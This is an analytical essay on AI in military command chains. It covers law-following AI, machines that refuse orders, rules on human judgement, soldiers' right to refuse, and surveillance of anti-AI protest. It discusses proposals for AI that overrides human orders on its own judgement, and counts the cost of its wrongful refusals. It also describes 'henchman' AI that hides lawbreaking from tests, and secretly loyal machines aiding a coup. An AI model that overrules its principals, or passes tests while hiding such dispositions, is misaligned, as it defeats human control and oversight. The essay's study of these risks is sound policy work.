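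Leaders may also find wrongdoing easier. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who argue that people who delegate wrongdoing seldom ask for it explicitly, but say what result they want and ignore how the delegate achieves it. A leader could get an illegal result from an AI without giving an order that a subordinate would recognise as illegal.

In the imaginary prison, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The American civil rights law she would use applies to a "person", which the AI is not. The staff were deceived, and the state O'Keefe and colleagues chose for the example has strong immunity from lawsuits. If a human warden had forged the note, she could have sued him. Fear of personal liability, one of the strongest restraints on officials, has no effect on an AI.

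AI could also make some refusals easier. A gunner could ask a model whether an order was lawful and get an answer in seconds, and an automatic record of the order could support her at a court martial. These benefits would depend on who trained the model and whether her lawyers could see the record.

### Could a machine refuse instead?

Grimal and Pollard want future military AI to refuse some human orders. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which separate systems would each check one aspect of an order. The AI would keep verifying the target and comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. It would also look for signs that the person giving the order was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If it found such a human error, it should reject the order even if it complied with the law of war. They apply the idea to nuclear launch orders as the most extreme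 test.

This would give machines much more freedom to refuse than American soldiers have. It would also require the machines to judge motives, which may not affect whether an attack is justified. A commander who wants revenge might choose the same lawful target as a calm commander would.

Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to a system that stops an aircraft from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. They acknowledge that such a system can fail, as it did on Boeing's 737 Max. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. A machine that overrules people can make the same kind of error by applying its rules correctly to false information.

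O'Keefe and colleagues propose a different standard, law-following AI. Under this standard, an AI agent in a high-stakes role, such as one in government, should serve the person it works for but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves that person. A henchman might obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention, so ordinary tests could fail to distinguish it from a law-following agent. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that before officials give an agent government power, they should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to.

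Earlier proposals often involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about laws as written. But a system that understands a law won't necessarily follow it, and threats of punishment may not help. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers sanctions such as destroying an AI agent or confiscating its assets, and finds many difficulties in designing them.

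It suggests instead that AI could adopt what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a guide to conduct and not just a list of penalties. Such an AI might comply even when nobody could punish it, and might respect a law's purpose instead of looking for loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers could build AI that behaves this way whether or not it has any mental states.

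If developers succeeded in building machines that can refuse orders, a machine could be better than a person at refusing first. It would have no career or family to protect and wouldn't need to wait for comrades to join it.

Applying human law to machines is still difficult. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to AI. Existing laws may also fail to cover acts that are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. The research is at an early stage, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus.

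### Would any army accept such a machine?

One objection is that no army would buy a weapon that might refuse to fire. Commanders need to know what their forces will do, and an enemy could exploit the weapon's rules, for example by putting hospital markings on an ammunition store. Davidson and colleagues also note that people may not trust AI to make legal and moral judgements in ambiguous situations. They wrote in 2025 that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use lawful. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that it would resist such limits from a supplier.

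But armed forces already require soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders. A machine that enforced a "no strike" list would only be applying the army's own policy. Generals might even welcome machines that refused to help a president bypass them. Armies are more likely to accept a few narrow grounds for refusal than the broad judgement that Grimal and Pollard propose.

The objection also does not counter the argument about coups. If armies will buy only machines that always obey, replacing soldiers with them would completely remove the check that refusal provides. That would be a reason to keep people in the posts where refusal matters most.

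### Who would decide when a machine should refuse?

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to decide what a machine should do when the law is unclear, and find a danger in each. The machine could follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, but they would then have enormous power, and nobody else could be sure what they had intended. It could follow the rulings of a committee or a court, but if a supreme court claimed to be the government, machines that always deferred to it would help it take over, whereas people would probably ignore it. The machine could also interpret the text itself, but then a clever user might find a loophole that no reasonable person would accept.

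One recommendation is to test the rules and the machines against as many strange and controversial cases as possible. This would help, but somebody would still have to decide which answers were right.

The South Korean crisis shows how little time an AI might have to judge an order. If asked to fly troops to parliament that night, it would have had to judge the declaration of martial law before any court could. Like Colonel Kim, it could have waited until someone explained the flight, or it could have asked for a second person's approval. Either requires less legal judgement than deciding whether a president is breaking the law.

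Military machines may not stop a coup just by refusing to join it. Davidson told AXRP that plotters could succeed if 10% of military machines were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But letting machines resist a coup on their own judgement would be even riskier, because they might attack a lawful government by mistake.

Law-following AI would also offer little protection from a leader who changed the law first. Davidson describes how elected leaders can fill courts and legislatures with loyalists and then legally remove the limits on their power. A person might refuse to enforce a cruel law that was properly passed, but an AI built only to follow the law would enforce it. Giving the AI its own moral principles would address this, but somebody would have to choose them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate guide for AI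 than values its developers choose.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cleverly worded justification will get a model to follow an illegal order. If a thousand drones run that model and receive the same message, there is about a 10% chance that all of them will follow the order. A thousand soldiers would be much less likely to all make the same mistake, because they have different knowledge and beliefs.

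### What would wrongful refusals cost?

A machine that refuses illegal orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones too. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are illegal. A machine that correctly refuses 90% of the illegal orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones would make 9 correct refusals and about 100 wrong ones. More than nine out of ten refusals would be wrong, even though the machine judged 99% of the orders correctly.

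Some of these mistakes could kill people. An air-defence system might fail to stop a missile heading for a city, or a drone might leave a trapped patrol without help. An enemy who expected a nuclear force to wrongly refuse an order might be less afraid to attack. After enough wrongful refusals, commanders would demand a way to override the machine, and a plotter could also use any override that one person could operate alone.

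The harm from a wrongful refusal depends heavily on the order. A few minutes' delay in intercepting a missile could be disastrous, but a machine that wrongly delays an order to surround a parliament would seldom cause comparable harm. It therefore makes sense to accept many more wrongful refusals when a government wants to use force against its own citizens or institutions than when an air-defence system is responding to an attack.

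Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents for such tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they are sceptical of a general ban because AI could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise more advanced systems, and foreign rivals might adopt it anyway. These are good reasons to use AI in many government jobs, but much weaker reasons to let it replace the people a leader would need to arrest lawmakers or fire on a crowd, since a democracy gains little from being able to do either more efficiently.

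## Rules for armed forces and for the policing of protest

Governments are now rewriting rules that partly determine whether people stay in positions where they could refuse orders. Most of these rules concern how much judgement a human must use before a weapon fires. They offer little to a soldier who uses that judgement and decides not to fire.

### What current rules ask of humans

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human doesn't have to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, according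 to DOD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The Pentagon can waive the review. A provision catalogued by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, would require the defence secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

The directive governs weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that tells a human crew where to aim an ordinary gun. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Software that issued orders might then face the same review as a drone that fires by itself.

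The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new version by the start of December.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A soldier who refused an AI-issued order might quote this definition, since software is not an individual. But under its last clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so the definition would be at most a supporting argument at her trial.

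The memorandum also makes it harder for suppliers to refuse. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use, and must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

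Pentagon planners already foresee less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes an April 2026 revision of the American targeting manual. The manual anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous ones. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the manual's predictions.

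Allies use slightly different words for the human role. The British and NATO wordings below come from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

| Policy | What it asks of humans | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The Pentagon, which can also change it |
| British defence policy, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | The Ministry of Defence |
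| NATO principles, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Each member state |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Appropriate care, trained personnel and senior oversight of the most consequential uses | Nobody |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, though it isn't legally binding. It calls for states to train personnel to understand what an AI system can and can't do, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce automation bias. It also calls for documentation that the relevant personnel can audit, and for a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

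Each armed force largely decides for itself what counts as "appropriate". A commander could claim that 20 seconds of review was appropriate for a target that was about to move. Neither the American memorandum nor the declaration protects a person who refuses an AI-directed order, so that person remains subject to ordinary military law.

Talks on binding rules have made little progress. On 21 November 2026, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting formal negotiations on a treaty. The convention works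 by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a text. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch thought it merely postponed the problem, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Even a strong treaty might not help soldiers who receive orders from software. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, and a gun crew that fires on a computer's instructions still provides human intervention of a sort. A government could therefore comply with a ban on such weapons by keeping the crew, even if it left them no time to think.

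### Who ordered this, and on what grounds?

One proposal is to require every order to have a named human author. AI-recommended orders already have one, so the rule would mainly affect AI-issued orders. Someone would have to put their name to each fire mission, so the crew would know whom to ask about it and a court would know whose decision to examine.

The rule causes delay and could also produce scapegoats. A lieutenant who has to sign 50 missions an hour will take the blame for mistakes he had no chance to catch, while the people who designed the system and set the pace avoid blame. A signature is therefore useful only if the rule also limits how many orders one person may sign, or makes whoever set the pace share responsibility.

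The Pentagon already uses signatures to influence decisions, though it does so to encourage approval. In September 2026, Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of equipment for stopping drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must now sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is reasonable for equipment that troops need urgently, but requiring an explanation only from people who reject strikes would teach them to approve strikes.

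If the grounds for an order were recorded, its named author could be held to account for them. The record could include which system proposed the target, the evidence for it, how often that system is wrong, and what the human reviewer looked at. The Pentagon has required something similar for software since 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", have a person approve changes that affect safety or security, and keep a record of the models and important datasets they used. It would be strange to keep less thorough records when AI helps choose a target to bomb.

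Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for orders than for code. The evidence behind an order may come from an informant or an intercepted phone, and an enemy who captured a gun crew's tablet could discover the source. Headquarters could instead send the crew a short label, such as "proposed by software, confirmed by an analyst on live video at 14:05", and store the full record for investigators and defence lawyers with security clearance. The crew could see from the label whether a person had looked at the target, and an enemy would learn little from it.

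A record could also harm the soldiers it is meant to protect, because response times would show who was deliberately responding slowly. A rule could forbid commanders to use the record to identify those soldiers, but soldiers would have to trust commanders to obey it.

### Time to ask, and training to know what to ask

A soldier with doubts about an order could hold fire and ask for clarification if the armed forces guaranteed not to punish the delay itself. Army doctrine already advises asking, but a crew with thirty seconds to act can't follow that advice. The soldier would also have to reach somebody who has seen the evidence, rather than a lieutenant who knows only what the crew has told him.

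How much harm the delay does depends on the target. A bridge will still be there in ten minutes, but a rocket launcher may have fired and left. Crews might also use the channel to avoid dangerous missions, as patrols in Vietnam avoided the enemy. An enemy who knew about the channel could put false markings on lawful targets to provoke questions. Armed forces could limit abuse by allowing one question per order and setting a time for the answer. Crews would need to know in advance whether to fire or stand down if no answer came in time. Standing down is the safer rule for an attack on a building, because headquarters can usually send the order again, but it could be disastrous in air defence.

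Training is the easiest of these proposals for an armed force to accept. The memorandum requires an AI curriculum for national security personnel that covers the limitations of current systems, and the Political Declaration mentions automation bias. The benefit of training is uncertain. The West Point cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that education was the reason.

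Lectures about bias may do little for an officer who has a minute per target. Exercises with planted errors would probably work better, since officers would learn how the system fails and commanders would learn how often officers notice. The planted errors should include wrong rejections, because officers who learn only to distrust the machine may repeat the mistake of the Vincennes. Training can't help a crew that receives only coordinates, so the coordinates need to come with a record or a label.

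### A right to refuse that a court would enforce

In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle proposes a much larger change. She argues that a government needs legal authority to use force, and that three groups of rules limit that authority. The first protects peace, for example by banning wars of aggression, the second protects democracy by requiring collective decisions before a country goes to war, and the third protects human dignity. At present, soldiers can refuse an order only if it clearly breaks the rules on dignity. Nohle would let them refuse any order they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds any of these limits, and a court could then decide whether it did.

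Ehren Watada, for example, would have got a hearing on whether the Iraq war was illegal. If the court had disagreed with him, he might still have avoided punishment, because reasonable lawyers shared his view.

The proposal would be less helpful to a soldier in a lawful war who suspects that an AI chose the wrong house to target, unless the order came with a record of what her commander had checked.

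#### Civilian control

Soldiers in a democracy obey because voters choose the government and the government commands the army. If every captain may judge whether a deployment is legal, unelected officers could block an elected government's policy.

Nohle replies that soldiers owe obedience to their superior officers and not directly to the civilian government, so the duty to obey is an imperfect tool for civilian control. The people have also used their laws to set conditions on the use of force. A soldier who refuses an order that breaks those laws is enforcing a decision the people made earlier.

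This is persuasive when everyone can see what the law requires, but people often disagree about it. In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine Black students from a mob trying to keep them out of a white school. Many Southern politicians claimed that the federal government had no right to impose desegregation. A paratrooper who sincerely agreed with them might have used Nohle's right to refuse. He would probably have lost in court, since federal judges had already ordered the school to admit the students, but the ruling would have come too late to protect them that morning.

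The proposal remains defensible, but the example suggests that courts would have to interpret "reasonably" strictly and should not count a belief that a federal court had already rejected. This narrower right would protect fewer soldiers than Nohle intends, but a political faction would find it much harder to exploit.

#### Discipline

Commanders also fear that soldiers with a right to refuse would use it whenever an order frightened them. Nohle answers that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to their comrades and superiors, not because the law compels them, and that ordinary people tend to obey too much. The American survey of troops' willingness to refuse fits the claim about obedience.

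Loyalty to comrades keeps a unit fighting, but it can also spread a refusal through the unit, as it did in France in 1917. A legal right to refuse might make the first soldier more willing to do so, and that soldier has the most influence on whether others join. Whether that is good depends on the order. A soldier who decides in the middle of a battle that the war is illegal endangers people who were relying on him. Armies could reduce the risks of refusal by letting soldiers challenge a war or a domestic deployment before they leave, and by restricting refusal in combat to manifestly unlawful orders.

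### Safeguards that don't need a brave soldier

Everything above depends on somebody being willing to object. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the worry that nobody will be left to do so as AI replaces officials and soldiers. Forethought wants rules written into law, because the Pentagon could rescind Directive 3000.09 at any time and no specific regulation covers general-purpose AI in the armed forces.

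- **Logs.** Agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs of how they use AI and treat them as federal records. Investigators could then reconstruct who asked for what. But the executive would hold the logs, much of the content would be secret, and there would be far too much for a congressional committee to read.
- **Automatic warnings.** Software would flag suspicious uses to a court or committee outside the executive. This would make the logs manageable, provided that the outside body could trust the software and had the power to act on a warning.
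- **Whistleblowers and auditors.** National security staff could legally take concerns to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have more capacity to inspect their AI. Some secrets would reach more people.
- **Limits on force.** The law would cap how much autonomous force one person can command, require several people to authorise its use, or confine weapons to certain areas. A coup would become harder, but so would a quick response to a real attack.
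- **Law-following AI.** Forethought supports this idea, but admits that it is still an open question which laws government systems should follow and how they should recognise a violation.

Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and considers this a real drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce military capability. By that standard, limits on using autonomous weapons inside the country seem best. They would hardly affect a war abroad, and they apply in the situation where a leader would most want an army that can't refuse orders.

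Logs and audits would be less useful in a coup, because a congressional committee reading them a month later would be too late to stop it. They are better suited to slow abuses, such as a surveillance programme that expands a little each year. In both cases, Congress must be willing to examine the records. Forethought expects more oversight when the president's opponents control Congress, so oversight may be weakest when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

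New law could come through the defence bill that Congress has to pass every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have already begun work on rules for AI and autonomous weapons. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the same bill may both restrain these weapons and speed up their arrival.

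### Can human approval keep up with war?

Most of the proposals assume that a person has time to check an order. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that nobody will have time to do so in a high-intensity war. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates they can't wrap or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past them and speeds up the belt again.

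If an officer can properly review 20 recommendations an hour but the software sends her 60, she will have a backlog of 120 after three hours. A new recommendation will then wait six hours for its turn, by which time most moving targets will have gone.

Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope in ways that leave a human officially in control while the machine makes the decisions. An officer might approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the software proposes, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach her. They reluctantly conclude that AI able to kill without human intervention is probably inevitable, and suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might even choose more compassionately than a hurried human with an AI assistant.

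They also mention an experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants as less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if an algorithm had selected them. If people see targets selected by an algorithm the same way, a human check may be weaker than it looks, even when there is enough time. It is very uncertain whether the effect carries over, because nobody in the experiment was making a life-or-death decision.

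The Pentagon shares the concern about speed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth as saying on 30 September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He was announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is still only planned.

Some of the pressure comes from staffing decisions. The US Army's goal of making a thousand targeting decisions an hour with 20 people gives each person 72 seconds per decision. Three minutes per decision would require 50 people, still a small fraction of the staff who supported the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. The army could afford the 30 extra reviewers if it can afford the missiles.

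Extra staff clear the backlog but don't make any single review faster. A three-minute review is too long when a missile is 90 seconds away, and in that case Hill and Gerras are right that a human approving each shot would only get in the way. Many armed forces already let ships' defensive guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. But much of war is slower. Even during the Iran campaign, Central Command typically scheduled strikes two days ahead.

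The comedy also suggests slowing down the belt, a remedy Hill and Gerras don't consider. A commander could set the software to send no more recommendations than the staff can check. There would be fewer strikes, and lives and perhaps battles could be lost against an enemy with no such limit. How many is unknown, because nobody has published a comparison of campaigns run at different speeds. In the meantime, the need for speed is a good reason to exempt missile defence from human approval, but not an attack on a house where a suspect sleeps every night.

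### Guards, courts or answers?

Governments have three main ways to respond to violence against AI companies and the officials who support them. They can protect likely targets, prosecute attackers, and deal with the grievances that attackers share with millions of peaceful people.

Protection works whatever the attacker's motive. Lubrano recommends building spare capacity into power grids, so that a single fire can't cut off a whole district, and urges companies to assess threats and improve security for their leaders and staff. Spare capacity also helps after storms and accidents. Bodyguards have more drawbacks. Councillors, unlike chief executives, usually can't afford them, and a councillor who meets residents only behind a security barrier will learn less about what they want.

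Prosecution targets actions rather than opinions, and it can stop a particular attacker from trying again. Its main weakness is that the police have to find the attackers first, which in Berlin has taken many months. Prison may also do little to deter someone who expects humanity to die soon or hopes to become a martyr. Informers helped the FBI break up the Earth Liberation Front's cells, but they can't help against someone who tells nobody their plans.

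Prosecutors can do harm if they stretch serious charges to cover minor acts, because a protester who faces a terrorism charge for sitting in a doorway has less reason to avoid more serious acts. Lubrano makes a related criticism of the American counter-terrorism strategy, which names far-left terrorism as a priority, arguing that investigators who look only at the left will miss some anti-technology violence.

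Addressing the grievances could reach far more people. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, thinks that violence appeals to some people because government seems unresponsive. In 2025 only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly. In June 2026, fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres, which Abrams argues might ease some of this frustration.

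That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and a moratorium on building in Ohio would mean little to someone who believes that a model in California will end the world. Some officials may also worry about appearing to reward violence. They can avoid this by responding to the peaceful majority's case on its merits. A councillor whose house has been shot at should still be able to vote on a project as he would have before the attack, whether for or against.

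It is also easy to overstate how much violence is related to technology. Abrams includes an alleged plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. According to a court document, one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose many concerns included data centres' water use. If that is the whole connection, a moratorium on data centres probably would not have prevented the plot.

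### Watching the critics

Police can also look for attackers before they act. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an office inside the Philadelphia Police Department that shares information between police forces, issued a confidential bulletin about data centres. Sledge and Biddle obtained a copy and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The office warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected protest, as an indicator of risk.

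The bulletin's evidence was mostly online posts. One anonymous user wanted to "burn down" data centres. Other examples included a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The analysts acknowledged having no specific information about plans for an attack in the area, but said three planned data centres could attract protests.

The bulletin can be defended on its own reasoning. It was meant to warn of a physical danger to buildings and computer networks, which people of several ideologies had written about attacking. The arson near Paris the month before and the shooting in Indianapolis four months later showed that the danger was real in a general sense. A police force would have looked careless if it had ignored the subject.

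But a correct forecast that someone may turn violent doesn't justify watching everyone who complains. So few protesters turn violent that attending disruptive protests is a poor predictor of whether a person will attack anything. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that the critics had "legitimate, popular political concerns". Abrams would have the police look only for signs of violent intent. A post that names a person and a date would qualify, as would evidence that someone is building a bomb, but a joke about *Dune* would not.

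Lubrano warns that treating critics as extremists could radicalise some of them. Anti-technology extremists already claim that the state uses technology to watch and control people, and they can cite a leaked police bulletin as an example. No study has measured how often such treatment radicalises critics. Treating critics as extremists could also deprive the police of their best source of warnings. Stop AI warned the police about one of its own founders, but a group that thinks the police regard it as a terrorist threat may keep such fears to itself.

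Companies assessing threats to their staff face a similar choice. Checking whether a man who threatened an engineer has bought a plane ticket is ordinary security. Compiling files on people because they organise lawful protests would frighten peaceful critics and tell the company little about who is dangerous.

Federal rules on such monitoring have become looser. The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance of individuals and from making arrests, searches or seizures based solely on AI output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised policy, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including these prohibitions, if other laws and government-wide rules allow it. The officer must document the reasons. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland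 Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule, and objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date.

### Troops at the gate

Suppose 400 people block the road to a half-built data centre, and three of them cut a hole in the fence. Software at a military headquarters combines drone video with social media posts and a police bulletin like the one in Philadelphia. It rates the crowd as a violent threat and recommends that troops clear the road. A general approves, and a captain receives an AI-recommended order to send in her company.

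The order may well be lawful on its face. American law generally keeps federal troops out of police work, but with exceptions, and lawyers could argue for months about whether one applies. An order to shoot people sitting in the road would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to push them off it probably isn't, so under current law the captain would refuse that order at her own risk.

The general's name is already on the order, so a rule requiring a human author would change little unless he also had to state what he had checked. A record of the evidence behind the order would be far more useful, because the captain could compare it with what she sees at the gate. It might show that the rating is based on 14 angry posts, 11 of them by people in other states, and a video of three people with wire cutters.

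She should be trained to ask how often such a warning is right. Suppose one protest in 100 turns violent, and the software flags 95% of the violent ones and 5% of the peaceful ones. Out of 10,000 protests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one in six flagged protests would be violent, even though the software sounds very accurate.

The captain doesn't need to decide in 72 seconds, because people sitting in a road will usually still be there in an hour. She can ask for the evidence, call a military lawyer and talk to the local police. If protesters start throwing petrol bombs at the guards, waiting becomes dangerous, but by then she can see without the software that the crowd is violent.

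If she decided the deployment was illegal, Nohle's right would let her refuse and defend her decision in court. Another captain could just as sincerely use it to refuse to protect the protesters from a hostile mob, which is the problem Little Rock raises. Forethought's safeguards would apply earlier. A law might require a second authority, such as a judge, to approve the use of troops against civilians, and a law-following system might decline to recommend clearing a lawful assembly. But the system would first have to recognise the assembly as lawful, and it might not if protesters were blocking a road, which is often an offence.

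Instead of obeying or refusing, the captain can report that she sees three people damaging a fence and several hundred sitting down, and suggest that the police arrest the three. That would deal with the only sabotage at the site without using soldiers against people whose offence is blocking a road.

The general could reject the first captain's suggestion and send another company. If the record had to be sent with the order, the second company's captain would learn that the first captain had asked for the evidence and what answer she got.
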